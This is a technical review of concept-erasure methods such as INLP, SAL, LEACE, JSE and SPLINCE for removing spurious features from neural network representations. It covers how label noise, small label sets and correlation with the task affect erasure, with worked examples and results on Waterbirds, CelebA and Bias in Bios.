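# Removing a concept whose label is unknown: what concept erasure can and cannot do when spurious features are unlabelled

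## Spurious features, representations and the erasure of a concept

Concept erasure edits the vectors that a neural network computes for its inputs, so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen property from them. The property might be the background of a photograph, the language of a document or the gender of a writer. Often it is a spurious feature, one that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not define it. Most erasers need a label for the property on every training example, and these labels don't exist for a spurious feature that has gone unnoticed.

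The standard example of a spurious feature is the background in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, pelicans, mallards) count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest, while the rest have the opposite background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

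A rule that looked only at the background would classify 95% of those images correctly. Ordinary training lowers the average error over all images, and relying on the background lowers it quickly. Measurements by Sagawa and colleagues fit this account. They trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and measured its average accuracy and its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst. After one pass through the training data, the network had 93.8% average accuracy on test images (with the groups weighted as in training) and 6.7% worst-group accuracy, close to the 95% and 0% that the background rule would score. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and its average test accuracy rose to 97.3%. Its worst-group test accuracy was still only 60.0%, compared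 with 50% for random guessing, so the network had fitted the exceptions without learning enough from them to handle new ones.

### Representations, directions and probes

In a classifier like this one, most of the network turns the image into a vector, and a final linear layer turns that vector into a score for each class. The vector, written X, is the image's representation, or embedding. It contains between 768 and 5,376 numbers in the models covered in *MANCE* (2026), a paper on erasure. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as the trace that some human-defined object or phenomenon leaves in the data. The type of bird is one concept and the type of background is another.

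*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example of how the background of a photograph can make a model misclassify the bird in it. Suppose the representation has only two directions, one running from land to water and the other from waterbird to landbird. A photograph of a landbird over water might sit at 0.7 towards water and 0.3 towards landbird. The model compares this vector with one vector per class. Because the model learned from many pictures of birds at sea, its vector for "waterbird" consists of 0.4 water and 0.6 waterbird, while its vector for "landbird" consists of 0.4 land and 0.6 landbird. The score for each class is the dot product of its vector with the photograph's, which gives 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10 for waterbird and −0.10 for landbird, so the model chooses the wrong class. If the water coordinate of the photograph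 is set to zero, the scores become −0.18 for waterbird and 0.18 for landbird, and the model chooses the right one.

The repair works because one direction encodes the background and nothing else, but a real concept may need several directions. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept's subspace, then replacing each representation x with (I − VVᵀ)x deletes the components along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The assumption that a concept occupies such a subspace is called the linear subspace hypothesis. Holstege and colleagues adopt it but acknowledge that a network trained on correlated data could have mixed bird and background features, or dropped one of them. They point to experiments in which networks tended to learn both. They also cite a result that, at least for two-class tasks, the linear information about the spurious concept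 matters more than the rest, because the final layer is linear and cannot use nonlinear information about it.

Some concepts fit the hypothesis very well. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports on embeddings of Swiss court summaries in German and French. Their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most, splits them into two clean clusters by language. But language is an unusually obvious concept, so it isn't safe to expect the same of a photograph's background or a writer's gender.

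Researchers usually find a concept's direction with a linear probe. They freeze the network, collect its representations of examples whose concept label Z is known, and train a linear classifier (typically logistic regression) to predict Z. If the classifier's weights are w, then w/‖w‖ is the concept vector, the direction in which the predicted probability of the concept rises fastest. The probe's accuracy on new examples measures how much of Z a linear classifier can recover from the representation. It doesn't show whether the network relies on Z for its task, since the final layer may give that direction no weight.

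### What erasure is for

In the Waterbirds case, the purpose of erasure is robustness. Once the background is removed from the representation, a new final layer trained on what remains can no longer use it to predict the label. Erasure for fairness uses the same operation, but the concept is something like gender or race, and the harm is that errors affect some groups more than others.

An alternative to editing vectors is to remove the unwanted information from the input. Holstege and colleagues note that this takes considerable resources with photographs. With text it is easy to try, but it leaves some of the information behind. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from online biographies, then trained classifiers to predict each subject's gender from the remaining words. On a sample with equal numbers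 of men and women in each occupation, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the classifiers reached 65.5% and 68.2%. Words like "husband" and "mother" remained, and so many other words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible.

Researchers also use erasure to test whether a model relies on a concept, by removing the concept and observing how the output changes. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. For example, it takes pictures that a classifier correctly recognises as deer and erases from their embeddings every concept outside a candidate explanation. An eraser that removes other information along with the concept will make the model look more dependent on the concept than it is.

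"Concept erasure" also refers to a different problem, that of stopping an image generator from producing a particular celebrity or painting style, as in *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) and the benchmark *EMMA* (2025).

### Datasets and measures

Much of the evidence comes from three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and Bias in Bios. CelebA contains photographs of celebrity faces, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. The spurious feature is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Bias in Bios contains 397,340 biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues gathered from the web. The task is to predict the subject's occupation, out of 28 options, from the text after the first sentence.

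The main measure for the two image datasets is worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so when they are the worst group, a single image changes the score by more than half a percentage point. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels and on another with a different mix of species in the minority groups. On the second version, most of the existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy, which suggests that part of their success had depended on which species were in those groups.

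The usual measure of gender bias on Bias in Bios is the gap in true positive rate (TPR). For surgeons, this is the percentage of female surgeons whom the classifier correctly identifies as surgeons minus the same percentage for male surgeons. One classifier in the original study, which used only the set of words in each biography, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so using it to recruit surgeons would have widened the existing gender imbalance. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes two ways to summarise the gaps for all 28 occupations in a single number, either by adding them up or by computing the correlation between each occupation's gap and its percentage of women. For the same word-based classifier, the correlation was 0.85 with names and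 pronouns in the text and 0.74 without them.

Leakage measures the representation itself, which worst-group accuracy and the TPR gap do not. It is how well a newly trained probe recovers the concept after erasure. The probe has to be new because an eraser may stop one classifier from recovering the concept but leave the information available to another. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) reports leakage as an AUC, which is 0.5 for a probe that guesses and 1 for one that separates the classes perfectly. The type of probe also matters. On a corpus of Swiss documents in German, French and Italian, a linear probe for language scored 0.999 before erasure and 0.577 after an erasure that used the true language labels. A small neural network still scored 0.923 on the same edited embeddings, so some information about language remained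 outside the two directions that the erasure deleted.

Utility is how well the edited representations serve their intended purpose. For Bias in Bios, that is predicting occupations, measured by accuracy. For the Swiss documents, it is search, measured by how often a document's counterpart in another language is among its ten nearest neighbours. The same erasure raised that figure from 0.492 to 0.969, even though the neural network could still identify the language. Such gains are not typical. When the task needs information close to the concept, more erasure tends to reduce accuracy, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) finds this trade-off on every dataset it tests, including Bias in Bios. *MANCE* also measures surgicality, which is how well probes can still recover a set of other concepts that the eraser should leave intact.

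### Degrees of missing information

All of these measures except utility require concept labels. Researchers who study erasure without labels therefore work on datasets that have them, hide them from the eraser, and bring them out again to score the result. Outside the laboratory the labels are often really absent. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, list privacy, legal restrictions and missing metadata among the reasons. Kiepura and colleagues add that the source of a text can get lost as people compile and repackage datasets. How much is missing varies a great deal, and the possible situations run roughly from the most information to the least:

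- A concept label on every example. Waterbirds is like this by construction, since the people who pasted in the backgrounds know what they pasted.
- Labels on a few examples. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) tries this on Waterbirds. With a label on every image, an existing training method reached 83% on the minority groups. The paper's own method, which had labels for only part of the images, fell 18 points short of that, and ordinary training gave 60%.
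- Labels or proportions that nobody can match to examples. A forum might know from a survey what share of its members are women, and hold all their posts, without any record of which posts the women wrote. Shao and colleagues describe an earlier method, AMSAL, that addresses unmatched labels.
- Related text. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, many users write a few lines about themselves. Such a profile may mention a degree, an employer or a native language, even where no field in the database records these things.
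- Only the concept's name. Adila and colleagues use the phrases "water background" and "land background", which a model that handles both images and text can convert into vectors. A language model supplied the phrases when they asked it what might bias the task.
- Only task labels. Vitry and colleagues start from a finished bird classifier and a set of new images with the correct bird labels but no word about backgrounds, and look for the spurious feature in the classifier's mistakes.
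- Only the embeddings. Kiepura and colleagues take a pile of document vectors with no annotations, no description of the unwanted property, no population figures, and no hint of how many classes it has.

The order is rough, because a paragraph of self-description can contain more about a person than a single gender label. Shao and colleagues report that erasure with such text often matches or beats erasure with the labels. A sharper difference comes further down the list. Anyone who has the concept's name at least knows what to look for, but with only task labels or only embeddings, the concept may be unnamed as well as unlabelled.

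Methods that train without group labels often still use them in the validation set, the held-out data on which researchers choose a method's settings. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) compares training methods by how much group information each one needs. On Waterbirds, Group DRO, which uses group labels throughout, reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy. JTT, which uses them only for validation, reached 86.7%. Validation labels are unusually helpful on Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately gave the validation set equal numbers of each bird on land and on water, which they could do only because they knew about the backgrounds. They warned that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

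## What the concept label does inside an eraser

A linear eraser replaces each representation x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Once fitted, it can be applied to any example, labelled or not. The concept labels are used earlier, to compute P from data, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that fitting any eraser requires them. The best-known linear methods, which date from 2020 to 2023, process the labels differently, but all use them to find directions to delete.

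Their shared goal is linear guardedness. A representation linearly guards Z when no linear classifier predicts Z from it better than a classifier that uses only how common each label is. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) formally defines this condition and treats the methods of its time as approximations to it.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a concept with two values, it works like this:

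1. Train a linear probe for Z.
2. Delete the component of every representation along the probe's concept vector.
3. Train a new probe on the edited representations and delete its direction as well.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The concept label Z is the training target in every round and is also used in the stopping rule. One round is rarely enough, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions several directions may each predict Z to some extent.

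Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, using labels computed from the vectors rather than assigned by people. They ranked words along the line from "she" to "he", then labelled the 7,500 words at one end male, the 7,500 at the other end female, and 7,500 near the middle neutral. At first, a linear classifier could tell male from female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. They also compared ten rounds of INLP with deleting ten directions that people had chosen by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man". Accuracy fell to 54.4% with INLP but only to 80.7% with the chosen directions. So with labels derived from one obvious direction, INLP removed gender information that the hand-chosen directions had missed.

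The drawback is that every round removes a dimension, along with anything else that dimension encodes. On Bias in Bios, using 300 classifiers to remove gender from the vectors of BERT, a language model, reduced the TPR gap (root mean square over occupations) from 0.184 to 0.095. Accuracy at predicting occupations also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### Spectral attribute removal

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, replaced the repeated classifiers with a single matrix decomposition. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), starts from the cross-covariance matrix of X and Z. Suppose X has d coordinates, and Z consists of k numbers, one per class, with a 1 for the example's own class and a 0 for the others. The cross-covariance matrix C then has d rows and k columns, and each entry is the covariance between one coordinate of X and one of Z. If both X and Z have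 mean zero, the estimate from n labelled examples is

C = (1/n) Σ xᵢzᵢᵀ

A singular value decomposition of C finds the direction along which the representations covary most strongly with Z, then the perpendicular direction with the next strongest covariance, and so on. SAL deletes the leading directions. The number it deletes depends on a threshold for how quickly the singular values fall, and can't exceed the rank of C.

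SAL uses Z only once, in the sum that estimates C, which makes it much faster than INLP. On the BERT vectors of biographies, computing the projection took 0.35 seconds with SAL and 35 minutes with INLP. SAL also deletes far fewer dimensions. On the GloVe vectors, deleting one direction left the gender classifier's accuracy at 100%, and deleting a second reduced it to 50.2%. With two classes and centred data, the two columns of C are negatives of each other, so one direction should have been enough. A likely explanation is that the vectors did not have mean zero, in which case the leading direction would mostly reflect the average word vector instead of gender.

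When the data are centred and the concept has two values, the single direction in C is the difference between the average representations of the two classes. Mean projection, the method in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), removes this difference. It removed gender information about as well with one projection as INLP did with 35, and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

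### LEACE and the cross-covariance

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that X linearly guards Z if and only if their covariance C is zero. The proof uses the class averages. The entry of C for coordinate i and class j equals P(Z = j) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]), so C is zero exactly when every class has the same average representation.

If the class averages are equal, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each example with its class average cannot raise the classifier's expected loss. The replacement makes all the examples identical, so the classifier can then do no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if a constant guess is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises, then no small change to the weights can lower the loss. Writing out that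 condition shows that the class averages must be equal.

Applying an eraser Px + b turns C into PC, so the eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when PC = 0. In other words, P has to send every column of C to zero. Many matrices do this. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, as measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

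Here μ is the mean of X. W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X (or a pseudoinverse, if the inverse doesn't exist). W rescales the representations so that they have the same variance in every direction. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WC, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula whitens x, picks out the component that covaries with Z, unwhitens that component and subtracts it from x.

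An example by Belrose and colleagues shows why whitening helps. Let X₁ and Z be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X₂ = X₁ + Z. Only X₂ covaries with Z. SAL would set X₂ to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁, which is independent of Z but still helps to reconstruct X₂, so the mean squared change is only 1.

LEACE deleted 17 dimensions to remove each word's part of speech (18 possible tags) from BERT. For the same task, INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one.

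In the LEACE formula, μ and W are computed from the representations alone, and Z enters only through C. The same formula also removes a Z made of continuous numbers instead of classes, provided that squared error measures how well a linear model predicts Z. This matters when a vector computed from related text replaces the label.

### The labels supply a subspace

C appears in the formula only inside Π, which depends only on the column space of WC, so multiplying C by any nonzero constant gives the same eraser. SAL deletes this same column space if it removes as many directions as C has. INLP also ends with a subspace, the span of all its classifiers' weights. A linear eraser therefore needs a subspace, and the labels serve only to estimate it. For a concept with k classes, LEACE needs at most k − 1 directions, no matter how many labels were used to find them.

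Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that two projections that delete the same subspace lead to the same predictions if the classifier's final layer is retrained after erasure without regularisation and the loss has a unique minimum. After a projection P, a final layer with weights θ computes θᵀPx, which is the same as applying the weights Pᵀθ to the original x. As θ varies, Pᵀθ takes every value perpendicular to the deleted subspace and no others, whatever else P does.

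The rest of P does matter when the layers after the eraser stay frozen. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information before every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B without retraining it. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, although both methods delete the column space of C. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69.

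Since only the subspace matters, LEACE ignores how strong a covariance is. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which the "concept" is a whole embedding from another model. If the cross-covariance between the two embeddings is invertible, the only eraser that satisfies PC = 0 is P = 0, and every representation becomes the zero vector, even if some of the covariances are tiny. A rich substitute for the label could therefore do more damage than a crude one, unless someone limits how many directions the eraser may delete. SAL has such a limit built in, since it ranks the directions by strength and deletes only the strongest.

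Work from 2025 and 2026 still relies on this machinery:

- *The Medium Is Not the Message* applies LEACE unchanged to document embeddings, and Kiepura and colleagues run it with cluster assignments in place of Z.
- *MANCE* starts with LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the variances of the classes differ most, because a nonlinear probe could use them. This step needs the labels as well.
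- Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters add a second constraint, that the covariance between X and the task label must stay the same. Their method is now known as SPLINCE.
- *MidSteer* (2026) uses the theorem on zero cross-covariance to derive ways of steering generative models.
- *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) recovers LEACE, SPLINCE and INLP as special cases of one framework. It also covers RLACE, a method from 2022 that trains a projection against a linear predictor of the concept.

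### What wrong labels do

If the labels only have to identify a subspace, some of them can be wrong without changing the result. Take a concept with the values 0 and 1. Suppose that a true 1 becomes a 0 with probability a, that a true 0 becomes a 1 with probability b, and that these errors do not depend on X once Z is known. Call the recorded label Z′. Its average is b for examples with Z = 0 and 1 − a for examples with Z = 1, or b + (1 − a − b)Z in a single expression. Because the errors are otherwise unrelated to X, it follows that

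Cov(X, Z′) = Cov(X, b + (1 − a − b)Z) = (1 − a − b) Cov(X, Z)

The cross-covariance gets shorter but points in the same direction, so with unlimited data LEACE would produce the same eraser from the wrong labels as from the right ones. The exception is a + b = 1, where the recorded labels contain no information about Z, the cross-covariance is zero and LEACE does nothing. If a + b is greater than 1, the vector reverses its sign but stays on the same line, so the eraser is still the same. The result extends to concepts with more than two classes, as long as the matrix of error rates is invertible.

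Research on noisy labels found the same factor long before LEACE. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows that flipping labels at a rate σ multiplies the difference between the class averages by 1 − 2σ, which doesn't change the predictions of a classifier based on that difference. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) reaches the same conclusion for classifiers that assign each example to the nearest class average. When the two classes have different error rates, *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) divides by 1 minus the sum of the two rates to recover the original average. An eraser doesn't need this correction, so using one doesn't require knowing the error rates.

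INLP has no such guarantee, because it uses the labels to train classifiers. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that the same errors change the probability of a positive label from η(x) to (1 − a − b)η(x) + b. If η(x) is a logistic function, the new probability generally isn't, so a logistic regression fitted to the noisy labels may find a different direction.

Everything here depends on the errors being unrelated to X once Z is known. A two-dimensional example shows what happens when they are not. Let the task label Y and the concept Z be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

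X = (Y + noise, Z + noise)

where the two noise terms are independent and equally large. The cross-covariance of X with the true Z is (0, 1), so LEACE deletes the second coordinate and leaves the task alone. If 20% of the labels flip at random, the cross-covariance becomes (0, 0.6), and LEACE deletes the same coordinate.

If the eraser is given a proxy for Z that copies Y on a random 30% of the examples and equals Z on the others, the cross-covariance is (0.3, 0.7), which points partly towards the task. The noise is the same in both coordinates, so whitening only changes the scale, and LEACE deletes the component along (0.3, 0.7). The component along the perpendicular direction, (0.92, −0.39), remains. It equals 0.92Y − 0.39Z plus noise, so it still contains part of the concept, and part of the task has been lost.

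| Label used to fit LEACE | Share of labels that are wrong | Cross-covariance with X | Weight of Y in what remains | Weight of Z in what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Z | 0% | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Z with random flips | 20% | (0, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy that copies Y 30% of the time | 15% | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.92 | −0.39 |

The proxy has fewer wrong labels than the randomly flipped set, because Y and Z agree half the time, but it gives a worse eraser. A proxy's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work, which depends on whether its errors correlate with something else in the representation, especially the task. More data can't improve the eraser, because (0.3, 0.7) is the exact cross-covariance, not an estimate.

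Many erasure experiments already use inferred labels. Shao, Ziser and Cohen used tweets whose ethnicity labels came from the demographics of each user's neighbourhood. Such labels could also follow income or region, and a tweet may contain traces of both. Belrose and colleagues had no part-of-speech tags for their LLaMA experiment, so they used the output of an automatic tagger. If the tagger makes most of its mistakes on particular words, its errors depend on X too.

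### How many labels the estimate needs

Even perfect labels give only an estimate of C. Suppose a concept has two values, a fraction p of the n labelled examples has Z = 1, and the representations are whitened so that each of the d coordinates has variance 1. The error in the estimated difference between the class averages then has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)) in each coordinate, so the total squared error is about d/(np(1 − p)). The part of the error along the true direction is harmless because it changes only the estimated vector's length. The other d − 1 parts tilt the vector, so LEACE deletes a slightly wrong direction.

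On the examples used for fitting, the eraser still works perfectly, because it removes exactly the covariance it measured there. On new examples, a difference between the class averages remains. He and colleagues show that when the concept's signal is strong compared with the error, the square of this difference grows with d/n and doesn't depend on the signal's strength.

An experiment on CelebA measured the effect with 85 pairs of attributes and four image models whose representations have 768 numbers. A linear probe for the erased attribute had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit LEACE. On new images, its average AUC was between 0.538 and 0.554 across the four models (a small neural network did far better). The data splits imply that each eraser was fitted on roughly 93,000 labelled images. For an attribute that half the images have, the formula gives a remaining squared difference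 of 767/(93,000 × 0.25), or about 0.033, which puts the class averages 0.18 standard deviations apart. That would allow an AUC of about 0.55 if the scores are normally distributed, so estimation error alone is large enough to explain the linear probe's AUC on new images.

Smaller sets of labels give much worse estimates. With 1,000 labels, evenly split, the squared error in the estimated difference is about 3.1, while the true squared difference is at most 4 in these units, even for perfectly separable classes. Rare concepts need more labels. When only 5% of the examples have Z = 1, it takes about five times as many labels to reach the same accuracy as with an even split.

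Random label errors make the estimate worse for a related reason. They shorten the cross-covariance without reducing the sampling error, so the same sampling error changes its direction more. For evenly split classes, reaching the same precision takes 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many if 20% of the labels flip at random and 100 times as many if 45% do. Unlabelled examples can improve the estimates of μ and W, but not the estimate of C.

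The effect of having few labels also depends on the erasure method. Shao, Ziser and Cohen trained a classifier to tell positive from negative tweets using 100,000 examples, but gave the erasers ethnicity labels for only 5,000 of them, repeating this with ten random subsets. In one version of the data, 60% of the positive tweets came from speakers of African American English and 60% of the negative ones from speakers of Standard American English. SAL, deleting two directions, reduced the TPR gap from 0.22 to 0.09 and kept accuracy at 75%, the same figures as with the full set of labels. INLP had also kept accuracy at 75% with the full set, but with 5,000 labels its accuracy fell to 59%, not far above chance. This is probably because a classifier with few examples and many dimensions can fit chance patterns, and INLP deletes a direction for every classifier it trains.

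## Why a correct label can still remove part of the task

A proxy that partly copies the task label makes the eraser remove some task information. A perfectly accurate concept label does the same whenever the concept and the task are correlated, and a spurious feature is by definition correlated with the task. Methods that work without concept labels therefore have this problem too. Even if one of them identified the background of every bird photograph correctly, LEACE fitted to those backgrounds would still remove some task information.

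### Two parts of the cross-covariance

The law of total covariance splits what LEACE and SAL remove into two terms:

Cov(X, Z) = E[Cov(X, Z | Y)] + Cov(E[X | Y], E[Z | Y])

E[Cov(X, Z | Y)] is the within-class part of Cov(X, Z). In Waterbirds, it comes from comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land, and landbirds on water with landbirds on land. Cov(E[X | Y], E[Z | Y]) is the between-class part. Waterbirds look different from landbirds and are also more often on water, so any feature that distinguishes the two classes covaries with the background.

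The representation is again X = (Y + noise, Z + noise), but Y and Z now have a correlation of 0.9, so they agree on 95% of the examples, as bird and background do in Waterbirds. Within a class, Y is constant and Z has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the within-class part is (0, 0.19). The class average of X is (Y, 0.9Y) and that of Z is 0.9Y, so the between-class part is (0.9, 0.81).

| Part of Cov(X, Z) | Task coordinate | Concept coordinate |
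|---|---|---|
| Within classes | 0 | 0.19 |
| Through the task | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Total | 0.9 | 1.0 |

LEACE deletes the direction (0.9, 1.0), which has a cosine of 0.67 with the task axis. Every label is correct, and more data would not change the result.

A linear classifier fitted after this erasure can only use the combination perpendicular to (0.9, 1.0), which is X₁ − 0.9X₂, or Y − 0.9Z plus noise. This combination averages ±0.1 when Y and Z agree and ±1.9 when they disagree. If the noise in each coordinate is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the classifier is right on 56% of the examples where Y and Z agree and 99.8% of those where they disagree. A classifier that used the task coordinate alone would be right on 97.7% of both groups. Because the concept Z has a negative weight in the score, a water background now counts as evidence against a waterbird.

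Holstege and colleagues found this reversal in real networks. They varied the correlation between bird and background in the Waterbirds training data and tested on images in which the two were independent. When 90% of the training images with each background showed the matching bird, ordinary training gave accuracies of 98.4% and 92.0% on the two matching combinations, but 77.5% and 72.9% on the two mismatched ones. After LEACE, accuracy fell to 61.1% and 78.6% on the matching combinations and rose to 91.1% and 95.4% on the mismatched ones. In one example, a heat map of the image regions that influenced the prediction showed that a classifier, after INLP, called a waterbird a landbird because of the water behind it.

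### Why probes use task features

INLP takes its directions from trained probes instead of averages. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a concept probe will often use task features too, even when the representation contains a clean signal for the concept. They assumed a frozen representation with separate coordinates for the task and the concept, in which the concept coordinates alone are enough to classify every example correctly. Their probe is a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

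The proof starts with a probe that uses only the concept coordinates, then rotates its weights by a small angle towards the task coordinates. The rotation weakens the concept's contribution by an amount proportional to the square of the angle, but adds a contribution from the task proportional to the angle. If the task coordinates also separate the two concept labels for the examples nearest the boundary, a small enough rotation moves all of those examples further from it. The other examples are far enough away that such a rotation does not make them the nearest. The best probe therefore gives some weight to the task coordinates.

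The condition concerns only the nearest examples, so the task does not have to predict the concept across the whole dataset. When the concept has a single coordinate, the condition is both necessary and sufficient. The same proof works with the task and the concept swapped, which gives one reason a task classifier uses a spurious feature even when the task features are enough.

INLP is especially likely to remove task features because it keeps deleting directions until no probe can predict the concept. In simulated data with a strong correlation between the concept and the task label, Holstege and colleagues found that INLP left classifiers with 55.7% accuracy on the task. INLP did worse with larger training sets, presumably because more data makes it easier to detect that the task features also predict the concept.

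They also ran a text experiment based on a design by Kumar, Tan and Sharma. The dataset, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first contradicts the second. The concept to erase is whether the second sentence ends with two exclamation marks. They trained a BERT model only on pairs without the exclamation marks, so it could not learn to use them as a shortcut. Erasing the concept should not have affected this model's accuracy. But the existing erasers, fitted on data where contradiction and the exclamation marks were correlated, reduced its accuracy, and the reduction grew with the correlation.

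### Joint subspace estimation

Holstege and colleagues propose joint subspace estimation (JSE), which estimates the task and concept directions together. It fits two logistic regressions on the same embeddings, one for Z and one for Y, and minimises the sum of their losses while keeping their weight vectors perpendicular. In the two-dimensional example, a separate probe for Z would tilt towards the task axis and a separate probe for Y would tilt towards the concept axis. Perpendicular vectors can't both tilt towards each other, so the summed loss is lowest when they lie on the two axes.

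Real subspaces may have several dimensions, so JSE repeats the fit in a nested loop:

1. Fit the pair of vectors.
2. If the task vector passes the tests below, project it out and fit a new pair. Continue until no task direction is left.
3. If the remaining concept vector passes the corresponding tests, add it to the concept subspace and delete it from the embeddings.
4. Start again, and stop when a concept vector fails.

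A concept direction passes only if it predicts Z better than always guessing the more common label, and better than it predicts Y. INLP already uses the first test. The second is new, and it rejects directions that belong to the task but also predict the concept. JSE runs both as t-tests on differences in cross-entropy, using a weighted average over the four combinations of Y and Z.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, at the strongest correlation tested, where 90% of the training examples with each concept value have the matching task label. In the test data, the concept and the task label are uncorrelated. RLACE is the trained projection from 2022.

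| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.7 |
| INLP | 71.8 | 57.4 | 48.1 |
| RLACE | 57.4 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| LEACE | 61.1 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| JSE | 87.8 | 74.4 | 63.4 |

On Waterbirds, JSE did as well as it had on uncorrelated training data (87.6%), while LEACE was worse than no erasure. On CelebA, JSE did about six points worse than on uncorrelated training data but still had a clear lead. But on MultiNLI, LEACE beat JSE by four points. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT makes the task and the concept overlap in the embeddings, which would violate the assumption JSE depends on.

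JSE assumes that the task and concept subspaces are perpendicular. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this need not hold exactly, because a high-dimensional space may contain perpendicular parts of both subspaces that are informative enough. They also tested JSE where the assumption fails, on simulated 20-dimensional embeddings with one task direction and one concept direction 75° apart. JSE found two perpendicular vectors that were each slightly off, so it deleted a little of the task and left a little of the concept. Its accuracy fell slightly but remained above that of the other erasers, which deleted part of the task direction even when the two features were uncorrelated.

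This is weak evidence that JSE tolerates overlap, because 75° is close to perpendicular. If the two vectors share the error equally, each is off by 7.5°. If the true directions were 45° apart, each would be off by 22.5°, but the simulation doesn't cover that case. The angle in a real network has to be measured.

JSE also does not preserve linear guardedness. In the two-dimensional example, it would delete the concept axis and keep Y plus noise, from which a probe could still predict Z fairly well because Y and Z agree so often. This would matter if the goal were to hide the concept, but it is harmless for a robust bird classifier, since the background can then influence the prediction only through its correlation with the bird.

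### SPLINCE and the refitted classifier

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters designed SPLINCE to protect the task without giving up linear guardedness. It satisfies two constraints:

P Cov(X, Z) = 0 and P Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y)

Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the representations least. Such a matrix exists if the column spaces of the two cross-covariances share no direction after whitening. The matrix is an oblique projection, so it moves points parallel to the deleted subspace, which is not at right angles to the subspace that remains.

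In the example, Cov(X, Y) is (1, 0.9), and the two constraints determine P completely:

Px = (1, 0.9) × (x₁ − 0.9x₂) / 0.19

SPLINCE preserves the covariance with Y, but the only information left is X₁ − 0.9X₂, the same combination that survives LEACE. SPLINCE multiplies both the signal and the noise in that combination by about 5.3, and the noise in the first coordinate now has about 50 times its original variance. Examples where Y and Z agree are still nearly impossible to classify.

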